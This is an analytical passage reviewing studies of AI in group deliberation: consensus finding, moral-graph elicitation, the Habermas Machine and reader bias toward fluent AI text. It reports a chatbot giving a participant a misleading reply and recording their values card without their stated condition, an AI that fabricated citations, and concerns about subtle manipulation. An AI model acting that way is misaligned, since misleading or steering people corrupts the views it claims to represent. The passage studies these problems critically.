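Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) describe a case with much higher stakes in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*. Between April and July 2024, they worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organisations, to look for common ground among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. They treated the participants as three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Each group first held its own dialogue, and about 120 people then took part in a joint one.

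Participants answered open questions and voted on one another's answers on a platform called Remesh. Nobody could vote on everything, so software filled in the missing votes with predictions. The organisers then looked for answers whose minimum agreement across groups was above a threshold. The minimum has a practical weakness when there are many groups, since a single subgroup with low predicted support can sink a statement that bridges the main divide, and the prediction may be wrong. So the organisers added a second route, using the formula behind Community Notes, the fact-checking feature on the social network X:

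predicted vote ≈ μ + i(person) + i(statement) + f(person) × f(statement)

Here μ is the general tendency to agree, and i(person) is how readily this person agrees with things. The last term is positive when the person and the statement lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions. The term i(statement) is the statement's appeal after allowing for its lean. If only one side likes a statement, the last term accounts for most of its support, so i(statement) stays low.

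A language model turned the selected answers into polished statements, and speakers of the local languages checked them against the originals. Representatives of all sides then had to agree that the statements were fair. After that, every participant voted on every finished statement, and the count included no predicted votes. But in *Collective Constitutional AI*, participants never voted on the reworded principles that went into training. The peacebuilders' final vote is much better evidence of endorsement because the people whose names a statement carries had read the text they approved.

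The process produced ten collective statements, five for world leaders and five for residents of the region. At least 84% of each group supported every statement. The five demands to world leaders had at least 90% support, and all three groups gave the highest rank to the demand for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages. A score means little without its formula. If support were exactly 84% in each of the three groups, multiplying the three figures would give 0.59, which is below the cut-off that Huang and colleagues used.

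These were large majorities on every side at a time when many of those involved doubted that a joint dialogue could work. But all the participants were peacebuilders, and Konya and colleagues warn against treating their views as those of Israelis and Palestinians in general. Nationality and experience of the conflict divide the groups, but they probably differ much less on whether to seek peace through negotiation. It is easier to get 90% support for a ceasefire from people selected for their commitment to peace. There was also no comparison group, so nobody can say how much the software contributed. The organisers call the project a case study and publish only selected results because the subject is sensitive.

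The clearest sign of good reasoning in the project came from a conversation, and it would not have shown up in an agreement percentage. One of the Israeli group's "red lines", things they would not accept from the other side, was justifying the attack of October 7th. When a small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders reviewed it, some worried that it would stop people from discussing why the attack had happened. They distinguished justifying the attack, which means claiming it was morally right, from explaining what caused it. Participants could then rule out the first and still allow the second. The distinction also proved useful for other statements.

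### Four ratings for one summary

Most of these projects ask participants one main question about a text, but Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked for four ratings in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations*. Their dataset, DeliberationBank, covers ten questions, including tariffs, health insurance and tipping. For each question, 300 Americans wrote their opinions, making 3,000 opinions in all, and five language models wrote 750 summaries of them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion, rated one summary from 1 to 5 on four scales, and compared it with a second summary.

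| Scale | What people judged |
|---|---|
| Representativeness | How far the summary reflects their own perspective |
| Informativeness | How much useful information it gives |
| Neutrality | Whether it presents the issue in a balanced way |
| Policy approval | Whether they would approve of policymakers using it to make decisions |

Using four separate scales is a clear improvement on a single approval score, because a reader can find a summary balanced and informative even though it omits their view, and someone who sees their view in it may still not want a government to act on it. However, the raters had not contributed to the opinions they saw summarised, so they were judging a text about other people's views rather than one written on their behalf. The scales also don't measure how well anyone reasoned.

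Zhu and colleagues do not report how strongly the four ratings correlate, although they have the data to work it out. If policy approval correlated mainly with representativeness, that would suggest people approve of summaries that include their views. If it correlated mainly with neutrality, tone would be the likelier explanation. Their comparison of 18 language models, scored from 0 to 1, offers some indirect evidence. The models differed by only about 0.02 on neutrality but by 0.05 to 0.10 on the other three scales. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model, came fifth overall, ahead of several larger commercial systems, mainly because of its high neutrality score. So a model can gain on neutrality without gaining equally on the other scales. But these model averages don't show whether the individuals who felt represented were also the ones who approved.

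The 18-model comparison also relied on predicted ratings. The researchers trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a summary. On the ten original topics, its predictions had rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.49 with people's actual ratings, depending on the scale. On two new topics, the correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.23. Any system that uses predicted approval may be similarly unreliable on new subjects.

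To see how minority views fared, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. For every model, people who said yes had lower predicted representativeness than the others. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. For comparison, the overall averages of the best and worst of the 18 models were only 0.07 apart. In a second analysis, software picked out unusual opinions on all ten topics. These averaged 0.036 lower in representativeness, compared with 0.001 lower for opinions picked at random.

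The pattern is consistent, but its cause is less certain. An unusual opinion resembles any general summary less closely, and DeliberationJudge had probably seen fewer like it in training, so part of the difference may come from the judge rather than the summaries. Even a fair summary would produce some difference. If one person in ten opposes a policy, the opponents should perhaps get about a tenth of the space, and they will feel less fully represented than the majority. The analysis doesn't show whether minorities received less than their share. To find out, researchers could measure how much of each summary covers the minority's view and ask the people who hold that view whether the description is accurate.

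Whatever its cause, the problem would barely show in an average approval score. On the scale participants used, a difference of 0.08 is about 0.6 points out of 5. If a tenth of participants rated a summary 0.6 points lower than everyone else did, the average would fall by only 0.06 points.

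## Asking which value is wiser: approval in the moral graph

Averages, products and minimums all measure how much support a text has when people vote. Klingefjord and colleagues think this is the wrong measure for values, because people's values improve as they meet new situations and notice what they had missed. They write that picking the average value, or the one with the broadest support, would mean "choosing the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge." Their alternative is moral-graph elicitation, in which participants judge whether someone who moved from one value to another became wiser.

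### From an interview to a card

The researchers use "value" in a narrow sense from the philosopher Charles Taylor, to mean a criterion for choosing that is not merely instrumental. If you are choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, you may want it to be open and to suit an intimate conversation. Opening hours are only a practical matter, but intimacy counts as a value because it is part of what you cherish in the friendship.

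Participants picked one of three questions for ChatGPT: a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, a parent asking how to deal with a 10-year-old who won't do his homework, or a user asking what weapons the January 6th rioters carried. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asked what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. People tend to reply with rules or slogans, so the chatbot also asked about choices they had made or people they admired, and what they or those people had paid attention to. It turned the answers into a card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The card "Igniting Curiosity", for example, lists signs of genuine interest and opportunities to guide the user towards their passions. Participants could ask for changes, and 97% ended up with a card. If a new card closely matched an existing one, the software offered the participant the existing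 card instead.

The paper includes one full interview, with the participant whose first answer to the abortion question was the most ideological by the researchers' measure. The participant wanted ChatGPT to tell the girl that she would be committing murder. After several questions about the participant's own life, the chatbot wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users keep to their religious beliefs. The participant objected that they could not encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow a false religion. The chatbot replied that the card would not guide conversations with all users. This was misleading, since the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, a 2023 report on the same study, describes the goal as one model that works for everyone. The participant refused again. The chatbot asked them to think only of their own conversations with ChatGPT,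 and they answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked them and accepted the card without adding that condition.

The transcript shows that someone can approve a card that omits what they care about most. It is a single, unusually difficult case, so it can't establish how often this happened.

The format also removes some disagreement before anyone votes. "Abortion is wrong" is a rule, so it can't become a card. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that many conflicts over values are illusory, because slogans conceal concerns that other people share. That is probably true of some slogans, but for a person who believes that abortion is killing, that belief may be the entire concern. Two opponents can both approve a card about finding wise mentors and still disagree about abortion as much as before.

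### What "wiser" means

The researchers define a person as considering value A wiser than value B in a given context if, once they have learned to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B. This might be because A clarifies what was important about B all along, or balances B against other things that matter.

Someone can prefer value A to value B without the connection between them that would make A wiser. They may be tired of B or now care about something else, which the researchers call a "shift in focus". In the parenting case, participants agreed that a person who moves from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity has become wiser, because both values aim at a sense of achievement and curiosity gets there more effectively. A move from curiosity to a healthy family environment would be a shift in focus, since family life is a different good and neither value replaces the other.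 This definition of "wiser" also lets people compare two values without first agreeing on a complete moral theory.

Participants did not apply this definition directly. GPT-4 picked out pairs of values in which one might be a wiser version of the other. For each pair, it worked out what both values were "really about" and what the change had clarified, then wrote a short first-person story. In the story about discipline and curiosity, the narrator used to rely on routines and role models but often felt exhausted and uninspired. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy excited the narrator, who went on to spend hours happily doing research. The narrator concludes that curiosity leads to growth more enjoyably and sustainably.

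Each participant read three such stories, which the software chose for their similarity to the participant's own card, and said whether the person in each story had become wiser. The 2024 paper lists the possible answers as yes, no and not sure. The Meaning Alignment Institute's 2023 report lists another, that the two values are unrelated or parallel concerns. That option is useful because it lets participants report a mere shift in focus.

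The moral graph links two values if a majority say that the change from one to the other made the person wiser. According to the 2023 report, the researchers also discarded a link if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were too widely spread.

### A graph with three values

This example uses three cards for the parent whose son won't do his homework: "Discipline", "Curiosity" and "Obstacle", which is about finding out what makes the work hard for him. Twenty people judge each story, and the votes are invented.

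| Change in the story | Wiser | Not wiser | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Discipline to Curiosity | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| From Curiosity to Obstacle | 12 | 4 | 4 |

Both changes have a majority, so the graph has two links, Discipline → Curiosity → Obstacle. On direct votes alone, Curiosity would win by 14 to 12. But Klingefjord and colleagues choose winners with PageRank, the method Google's founders developed to rank web pages. In PageRank, a hypothetical reader starts at a random card. At each step, the reader follows a link to a wiser card with probability 0.85, the usual setting, and otherwise jumps to a random card. If a card has no outgoing link, the reader always jumps. A card's score is the share of time the reader spends on it.

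Let b be the share that each card receives from random jumps. The three scores are then:

- Discipline: b
- Curiosity: b + 0.85 × b = 1.85b
- Obstacle: b + 0.85 × 1.85b ≈ 2.57b

The scores must add up to 1, so b is about 0.18. Discipline scores 0.18, Curiosity 0.34 and Obstacle 0.47. Obstacle scores highest because Curiosity's win over Discipline also counts towards Obstacle's score, although nobody compared Obstacle with Discipline. Klingefjord and colleagues liken this to hiring for an unusual job by asking everyone for the best person they know, then following the chain of referrals.

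This only works if wisdom carries over from link to link. The researchers say this assumption seems to hold for at least one step but needs more research. The scores also don't reflect the size of each majority in this example, where no card has more than one outgoing link. They would be the same if all 20 people had answered "wiser" both times.

If a majority also thought that moving from Obstacle back to Discipline made someone wiser, the links would form a cycle. Every card would score one third, so none would win. Klingefjord and colleagues expect cycles where a dispute is really about power, with one side bound to lose. They suggest handling such disputes with separate personalised models or an ordinary vote.

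### Three kinds of approval

The researchers recruited 500 participants to match the US population on age, sex and political affiliation. Participants took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 distinct values and 100 links between them. The links formed only one small cycle, and the researchers ignored the links in it when they combined the results. In some cases a Republican and a Democrat who started from different values both judged the same third value wiser than their own.

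The reported successes combine approval of three different things:

| What participants approved | Main results |
|---|---|
| A card | 95% felt that the merged version of their card represented them well |
| A change from one value to another | A majority supported each link; of 71 candidates with enough votes, the researchers dropped 2 over direction |
| The process | 89.1% felt well represented, 71% said it clarified their thinking, and 75% gained respect for other participants |

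High approval of one part of the process doesn't imply high approval of another. A participant can recognise themselves in a values card and still reject all three stories, or enjoy the interview and never think about the graph. Only judgements about the changes in values in the stories bear directly on wisdom, and the exit survey had no questions about those.

The best-known result, that 89% thought the outcome fair, comes from a narrow question. The researchers showed participants their own value beside two neighbours in the graph, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and asked whether the participant's value had ended up in a fair position. Elsewhere the paper applies the same figure to the whole graph, and also to people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning one ahead of their own. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues,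 2025) describes it as agreement that both the process and the output were fair. These are different claims, because someone can think their value sits fairly between two others without having a view on the remaining 82.

Klingefjord and colleagues had a comparison group, which many such studies lack. They ran two exercises on Polis with 300 people each, one repeating the public consultation behind *Collective Constitutional AI* and the other using the abortion question. Participants in the moral-graph study gave higher ratings on every relevant survey question than the Polis participants did, which makes it less likely that they were just being polite about a research project. But a chatbot that spends several minutes asking about your life may make you feel represented whatever happens to your card afterwards. To isolate the effect of the graph, the researchers could give everyone the same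 interview and then have half of them take an ordinary vote on the cards.

Another test suggests that participants were not approving everything they saw. The researchers showed people six cards, some from other scenarios, and asked which were wise to apply to the question they had chosen. People selected 38.2% of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3% of those from the others. Klingefjord and colleagues take this similarity as evidence that the values generalise to new situations. It could also mean that the cards are general enough to suit almost any request for advice. The software had favoured cards close to the person's own value, which would bring the two percentages closer together under either explanation.

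The Meaning Alignment Institute acknowledged in 2023 that the survey was limited because participants had not used a model trained on the graph. It predicted that satisfaction would probably fall once moral graphs had real consequences that some people disliked.

### Did the stories suggest the answer?

Klingefjord and colleagues write that they "craft the stories to imply the kind of wisdom upgrades" they had in mind. They did this because voting on which value is "wiser" is unfamiliar, and participants found the question easier to judge in a story. A story also contains an argument, so people could learn from it before voting, much as they would in a discussion.

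However, the stories also contain the verdict. The astronomy narrator was tired and uninspired before the change, was happy after it, and calls the change an insight. It would be odd to answer that this person had become less wise. The narrator is also an adult with a hobby, while the parent's question is about a boy who would rather be at his computer. A participant could truthfully say that the narrator had become wiser and still doubt that curiosity will get the boy to do his homework.

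A story in the other direction would be easy to write. Someone follows their curiosity through a dozen hobbies and masters none. Then a piano teacher persuades them to practise scales every morning, and within a year they can play the music they love. They realise that their curiosity had needed discipline.

A control experiment could randomly assign people to read one version or the other, with the same two cards and equally good prose. These are invented results for the share who say that the narrator became wiser:

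| Original story | Reversed story | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | People judge the values |
| 80% | 80% | People accept whatever change the story presents as growth |
| 80% | 60% | Both, with the story counting for more |

In the last case, the two figures average 70%, so people lean towards "wiser" by 20 points above an even split, whichever way the story runs. The direction of the change shifts the answer only 10 points above or below that average. In the study itself, both effects would count as support for the link.

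People could give reversed stories high approval without being gullible, because a rigid person may become wiser by discovering curiosity and a scattered person by discovering discipline. But whether moving from Discipline to Curiosity made someone wiser would then depend on the person, so a link between them in the graph could not represent a general improvement.

A neutral version, with the two cards and no story, would be harder to interpret. If approval fell, the story might have been nudging people to approve, or it might have given them an explanation they needed. It would be more useful to add a question taken from the definition, asking whether this person would still need to attend to discipline when motivation is a problem. Someone who merely likes curiosity better could answer yes, which would show that they had called it "wiser" only because they preferred it.

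*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants considered whether to sacrifice one life to save five. Advice from ChatGPT influenced their answers whether or not it came with an argument. Direct advice differs from a story about a stranger, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, the result means that a "yes" after a story is poor evidence that the story's reasons persuaded the participant.

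Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say that the stories are "no guarantee" that people mean "wiser" in the intended sense, that GPT-4's biases could affect the results, and that researchers still need to find out how far a convincing story can sway participants. They suggest replacing the generated stories with real changes of mind from users' conversations. These would be better evidence, though people also tend to describe their own changes of mind as progress.

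The Meaning Alignment Institute's 2023 report considers a future in which a superintelligent AI extends the graph and humans check the additions. It argues that this would work only if moral reasoning is "hard to counterfeit", meaning that an AI can't make arbitrary changes of value sound good. A reversed-story experiment would test this condition. If GPT-4 could win majorities for both directions of the same change, the condition would already have failed with a 2023 model.

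### Few cycles

The researchers describe the graph as coherent because it contains only one small cycle. Some of that coherence comes from their own rules. According to the 2023 report, they make no link where people disagree about its direction or where it would create a loop.

The graph is also sparse. Eighty-five values can form 3,570 pairs, so 100 links leave at least 97% of the pairs unconnected. Even where links form a loop, random directions usually won't make it a cycle. The three links in a triangle can point in eight combinations of directions, and only two of these go all the way round, so a cycle would occur by chance one time in four. For a loop of five values, it would occur one time in sixteen. Researchers could test whether one cycle is surprisingly few by keeping the 100 links, assigning their directions at random many times and counting the cycles each time. The institute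 has published the data, so this test would take little effort.

Even if the graph had fewer cycles than expected by chance, there would be two possible explanations besides wisdom. The first is GPT-4's influence, since it helped decide which changes to present as improvements. If its ranking of values was consistent and participants mostly accepted the stories, the graph would reproduce that ranking and have few cycles. Reversed stories would also help test this explanation.

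The other explanation is shared convention. Any group with a common ranking will produce a graph without cycles, whether or not the ranking is wise. Contemporary Americans may broadly agree that a good adviser encourages curiosity and self-reflection rather than simply insisting on discipline or obedience. Parents in another time or place might have drawn many of the same links in reverse, just as consistently. Klingefjord and colleagues say it remains to be seen how the method works in very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. If people there drew the same links, convention would be a less likely explanation, though the test would need stories that did not all come from the same model.

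The study's best evidence that the graph captures more than convention comes from participants with relevant experience. Sixty conversations were with participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, and their most common value was "Informed Autonomy", with 22%, or about 13 people. As the researchers added votes from more participants, this value rose towards the top of the PageRank results, while its position by direct votes slipped slightly. The researchers had not given these women extra weight, so the rise is consistent with the graph detecting expertise. But this is one value in one scenario, about four in five of the women had expressed a different one, and autonomy is a popular ideal in the United States anyway.

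### Work since 2024

Training a model on the graph and asking people whether its advice is wise would test the outcome directly. In the funding proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned to fine-tune an open-source model on data based on the same theories of moral learning and have crowd workers evaluate it. The project's final report contains no results and refers readers to the institute's newsletter.

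The Meaning Alignment Institute has since shifted its focus from the moral graph to the character of models. Lowe presented its work on "model integrity" as a continuation of the moral-graph paper. A model has integrity in this sense if it acts consistently on coherent values that people can inspect. In February 2026, the institute's *Model Integrity and Character* argued that Anthropic's new constitution, a long description of its Claude models' character, serves integrity better than OpenAI's list of rules. The institute's list of posts as of April 2026 includes no repeat of the 500-person study.

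Edelman and colleagues return to the moral graph in their 2025 paper as an example of how to separate lasting values from slogans and passing wants. They criticise systems that store values as free text, partly because it is hard to distinguish what users would have said themselves from what a model suggested and they "simply accept". They write that user satisfaction may then reflect either successful elicitation or subtle manipulation. They think a more structured idea of what counts as a value offers some protection. A card makes it easier to see what someone has approved, but a model still writes the card and the stories. The paper lists an open question about how to tell whether an AI is giving people genuine moral assistance or subtly manipulating them.

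## The preference for AI over human mediators, and how much of it is wording

GPT-4 wrote every story in the moral-graph study, so the participants' approval doesn't show whether they would have liked a person's writing as much. Tessler and colleagues made that comparison for group statements in their 2024 experiments and found that people preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those of human mediators.

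The researchers randomly chose one member of each of 75 six-person groups to be the mediator. They trained the mediators to write group statements and promised them a generous bonus for each statement their group preferred. The other members wrote their opinions as usual, then rated and ranked two statements, one from the mediator and one from the machine. The human mediators had no critique stage, so the experiment compared only first statements.

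Members preferred the machine's statement to the person's 56% of the time. A statistical model that allows for differences between participants puts this figure at 57.5%, with a margin of error from 53.5% to 61.4%. The preference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. If five members each had a 56% chance of choosing the machine's statement, independently of one another, the person would still win the majority vote in about 39% of groups.

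The machine's statements also scored higher on the seven-point scales, with odds ratios of 1.36 for endorsement and 1.54 for quality. If half of the members rated the person's statement "agree" or higher, an odds ratio of 1.36 means that about 58% would rate the machine's statement that highly. For quality, 50% would become about 61%. So members agreed somewhat more with the machine's statement, and didn't merely choose it as the better of two they disliked.

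### More than the author differed

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the human mediators were amateurs. Professional mediators spend much of their time talking to people, asking why they hold their positions and trying out compromises, but these mediators had one attempt at writing a short text. The bonus also made the task a competition for votes, so a mediator who told the group something unwelcome but useful risked losing money.

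The machine also submitted the winner of a simulated election among sixteen drafts, while the person submitted the only draft they wrote. This could give the machine a large advantage. Suppose its drafts are no better on average than the person's, and the appeal of drafts follows a bell curve. The best of sixteen will then be about 1.8 standard deviations above the typical draft. The reward model can't reliably find the best one, but even if its predictions correlated with real appeal at only 0.3, its pick would be about half a standard deviation above the typical draft. That would win roughly 65% of comparisons if readers always chose the more appealing text.

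The 0.3 is invented, but the example shows that a machine could score well above 56% even if it wrote no better than the person. The comparison is still fair for someone deciding whether to use the system, because the selection is part of the product. Comparing the machine's first draft with the person's would better explain why the machine won, as would letting the person write several drafts and having the reward model choose among them.

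The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105 for the human mediators, even though the researchers had used several pilot tests to get longer statements from the mediators. Length affected rankings, endorsement and quality ratings. When Tessler and colleagues controlled for length, members still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly. Their main article reports this result only for endorsement, so length may explain more of the 56% figure and of the quality ratings.

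Controlling for length also removes some of the effect of content, because extra words sometimes add substance. Twenty-one words leave room for a second reason, or for acknowledging that some members worry about pupils voting as their parents do.

The system's designers make fairly modest claims. In 2024 they wrote that its main promise was speed, fairness and scale rather than "superhuman" mediation. It produces statements in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues describe human mediators as competitive with the AI in groups of five, and put more weight on groups of a hundred or a thousand, where no person could read and combine all the opinions.

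### What outside readers noticed

Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, judged the statements on nine qualities. In the results below, p is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two kinds of statement were alike.

| Quality | Machine's statements compared with people's | p |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and informative | More | 0.001 |
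| Illogical | Less | 0.022 |
| Reads like the writer's individual opinion | Less | 0.028 |
| Captures the majority's view | Better | 0.037 |
| Fair summary of the opinions | No difference found | – |
| Includes the minority's view | No difference found | – |
| Polarising | No difference found | – |

The largest difference was in clarity and information, and it is the only one that passes a common strict correction for multiple tests. Testing nine qualities gives a good chance of finding a difference or two by luck, so the correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by nine, which gives about 0.006.

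These ratings favour the wording account over the other two, though not decisively. If the machine had won by reconciling the members' views better, outsiders might have rated its summaries as fairer or more inclusive of the minority, but they did not. The better score for capturing the majority's view somewhat supports the acceptability account, because a statement closer to what most members think will win more of their votes. Only the "less illogical" rating directly suggests better reasoning, and readers can mistake smooth writing for sound logic. "Informative" is also ambiguous, since a text can inform people by containing more or by explaining the same things better.

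The lack of differences in fairness ratings is also weaker evidence than it seems. Readers can judge clarity from the statement alone, but to judge whether it is a fair summary, they have to keep several opinions in mind and compare each with the text. Fairness ratings are therefore likely to be noisier, so a real difference could more easily go unnoticed.

The 2024 article's one-page summary lists "perceived fairness" among the qualities on which outside judges rated the machine higher, although the detailed results show no difference in their ratings for fair summary. The claim probably rests on the finding that the machine's statements read less like one person's opinion. In 2026, the designers said these statements seemed more impartial. But a statement can sound impartial and still be unfair because it leaves somebody out.

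### A moderator that writes nothing

Mediators also run conversations, and in that role AI has matched human moderators but has not been preferred to them. *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023) describes a video platform that hosts group discussions without a human moderator. In 2020, about 157 people used it to discuss solar power in Tokyo as part of a Deliberative Poll, in which a cross-section of the public answers a survey, discusses the subject in small groups and answers again. They were about as satisfied as participants in an earlier in-person event in Japan, which covered a similar topic and had human moderators.

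The platform's moderator writes very little. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes how it runs a queue of speakers, cuts off monologues, privately encourages quiet members to speak and displays arguments that the organisers have vetted in advance. It has no persona, takes no positions and produces no summaries. Participants can't have been responding to fluent prose, and they showed no preference for the moderator over people.

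One would expect this if the Habermas Machine's advantage comes from its writing, but the comparison is weak evidence because one study measured satisfaction with a whole event and the other measured a choice between two short texts. The 2020 and in-person events also had different participants and took place years apart, so there could be a real difference between them despite the finding of parity.

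Later trials assigned people to a format at random, a much better design. Herne and Grönlund, in *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?*, divided 671 Finns among face-to-face and Zoom groups, both with human moderators, and groups on an automated platform. In all three formats people learned about the issues, and their opinions moved in the same direction and became less polarised. The format made no difference overall. The 2026 chapter on the platform reports mostly similar results from a trial in Nepal. These trials measured learning and changes of opinion, not approval, so they don't show which moderator people would have chosen.

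### How wording can raise a rating

Here are two versions of a statement that the voting-age group might receive:

- "16-year-olds should vote in council elections. Not all of us like this. Check after four years if it worked."
- "We believe that 16-year-olds should be able to vote in council elections. While some of us have reservations, a review after four years would show whether the change had worked."

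Both make the same recommendation, admit the same disagreement and propose the same review. The second is just as specific as the first, so its appeal doesn't depend on being vague, but it may well get higher ratings. It is easier to read, and people tend to think better of an idea when it is easy to take in, a quality psychologists call processing fluency. It is longer, so it looks more thorough. It moves from a belief to a reservation to a safeguard, which makes it resemble a weighed argument even though it contains no more argument than the first. Its even tone also makes it sound as if it came from a group rather than from one member in a hurry.

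Some of these effects appear when researchers ask people to judge logic. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave readers two unlabelled texts on the same topic, one by an AI and one by a person, and asked how well each was argued. Some readers treated smooth writing as a sign of good reasoning. Those who preferred the AI's text praised it for citing relevant studies, which the AI had made up. Readers who had first been taught some logic focused more on the arguments, while the others relied more on meaning and personal feeling.

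This is a reason to be cautious about the outsiders' "less illogical" rating for the Habermas Machine, but it doesn't show that AI prose has a built-in advantage. The human text scored higher in both groups, by 3.78 to 3.46 among the instructed readers and 4.20 to 3.56 among the rest, and the readers who liked it called it smooth. With only two texts, it's also impossible to separate the general features of AI writing from the quirks of one example.

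Larger experiments suggest that the advantage depends on who is reading. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked graduates of creative-writing programmes and three AI models to write short passages in the style of well-known authors. Writers and models worked from the same detailed content brief. Then 516 college-educated general readers and 28 readers with creative-writing degrees compared the passages in pairs, without knowing who had written them. The next table shows the share of choices for writing quality that went to the AI. The shares for prompted models are converted from the published odds ratios of 1.82 and 0.13.

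| Readers | Prompted AI | AI trained further on the author's complete works |
|---|---|---|
| General | about 57% | 70% |
| With creative-writing degrees | about 27% | 58% |

General readers preferred the prompted AI by about the same margin as the members of Tessler and colleagues' groups, while trained readers rejected it almost three times out of four, partly because its clichés put them off. After further training on an author's books, the models used fewer clichés, and the trained readers came to prefer the models' writing.

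People who rate group statements are general readers, as were those whose ratings trained the Habermas Machine. Professional mediators or editors might rank the same statements differently. But originality matters in fiction in a way that it doesn't in a group statement, so a phrase that would spoil a short story might do no harm in a statement about council elections.

General readers also hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on quality was 0.08 when the AI was only prompted, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers. A 57% preference can therefore be a slight lean across thousands of personal choices, without any consensus about which passages are better. The same could be true of the Habermas Machine's 56%.

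Another experiment varied the subject matter less. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) used pairs of abstracts, the short summaries at the top of research papers. Each pair described the same research, with one abstract by its human authors and one by an AI. The researchers asked people with relevant expertise to edit an abstract until it was good enough for an imaginary conference, and paid them in a way that rewarded acceptance. Other experts then acted as reviewers.

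When the editors didn't know who had written an abstract, they changed the AI's text less and found it more readable. Editors with PhDs were a partial exception, since they edited the AI abstracts more extensively. Leaving a text alone is a kind of approval, and here that approval seems to have come largely from ease of reading. The reviewers accepted AI and human abstracts at similar rates, but they read the edited versions, so the editors may have already fixed problems in the human abstracts that the reviewers would have marked down.

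If group members behave like these editors, fluent writing could affect the revisions as well as the ratings. Members may criticize a well-written first statement less, including its content, and so give the Habermas Machine less to revise.

The closest thing to a test of style with the content held fixed comes from literature. In 1947 the French writer Raymond Queneau published 99 versions of one trivial story, each in a different style. For *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took thirty of these in English translation, had GPT-4 retell the story in the same styles, and asked 556 people which version matched each style better.

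Without labels, people chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time. This is almost exactly the preference found for the Habermas Machine, even though both writers told the same story and nobody's political views were at stake. Differences in execution alone can therefore produce a preference of this size, but this doesn't establish that they did so in the mediation experiment, because matching a style such as "Cockney" or "science fiction" is a different task from stating what five people agree on.

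### When readers know that an AI wrote it

Haverals and Martin showed other participants the same pairs with labels. When the labels were correct, the share choosing GPT-4's version fell to 47.8%. When the researchers swapped them, so that GPT-4's text appeared under Queneau's name, the share rose to 61.5%. The midpoint of these two figures is 54.7%, close to the result without labels. The text itself therefore accounted for about five percentage points above an even split, and the label moved the result by about seven points in either direction. Some of the labels' effect may come from respect for a famous author rather than suspicion of AI. The researchers repeated the test with neutral labels, but only with AI models as judges.

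Those models were more biased by the labels than the people were. Thirteen of them chose GPT-4's version 29.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 64.1% when they were swapped, a gap of 34 points, compared with 14 for people. Projects that use a language model to predict approval should therefore keep the source of a text out of the model's instructions.

Learning that AI helped write a text can also change what readers think of its author. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) had 261 Japanese participants rate the supposed writers of letters, speeches, news reports and other texts. They then told participants that an AI had generated or edited some share of the text, from none to all of it, and asked them to rate the writer again. GPT-4o had in fact written everything, with light human correction. The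 disclosure lowered ratings of the writer's trustworthiness, competence, caring and likability, although the text had not changed.

The ratings fell most for personal and social writing, where readers felt that sincerity and effort were lacking. They fell less among people who knew more about AI. A group statement is less personal than a thank-you letter but more personal than a news report. Readers don't expect it to express one person's feelings, but it begins with "we", and a group member could object to a machine using that word on their behalf.

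The main evidence on deliberation itself comes from a German survey reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025). The survey gave 1,850 people descriptions of tasks such as summarising contributions, checking facts and recruiting a balanced group, and randomly varied whether an AI or a person would do each task. Respondents were less interested in taking part when an AI did it, and rated the process lower on an index covering fairness, trust and room for diverse views. This "AI penalty", as the paper calls it, was larger among people who saw AI as risky and smaller among those who saw it as beneficial or tended to think of it as human-like.

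The German result seems to contradict the Habermas Machine's, but Sharoff (2026), comparing the two in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, points out that the German respondents never saw anything an AI had produced. They could judge only the idea, whereas the British participants were judging text an AI had written. Someone can dislike the idea of a machine summarising their views and still prefer its summary to another person's.

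What people knew about the author varied a good deal among these experiments:

| Experiment | What people judged | What they knew about the author |
|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues | Two group statements | That an algorithm wrote group statements |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Two literary passages | Nothing |
| Cun and colleagues | Two arguments | Nothing, but at least 90% guessed correctly |
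| Hazra and colleagues | An abstract, by editing it | The truth in some conditions, nothing in others |
| Haverals and Martin | Two versions of a story | Nothing, the truth or the reverse of the truth |
| Nakano and colleagues | The author of a text | Nothing at first, then a stated share of AI writing |
| Jungherr and Rauchfleisch | Descriptions of tasks | Whether an AI or a person would do them |

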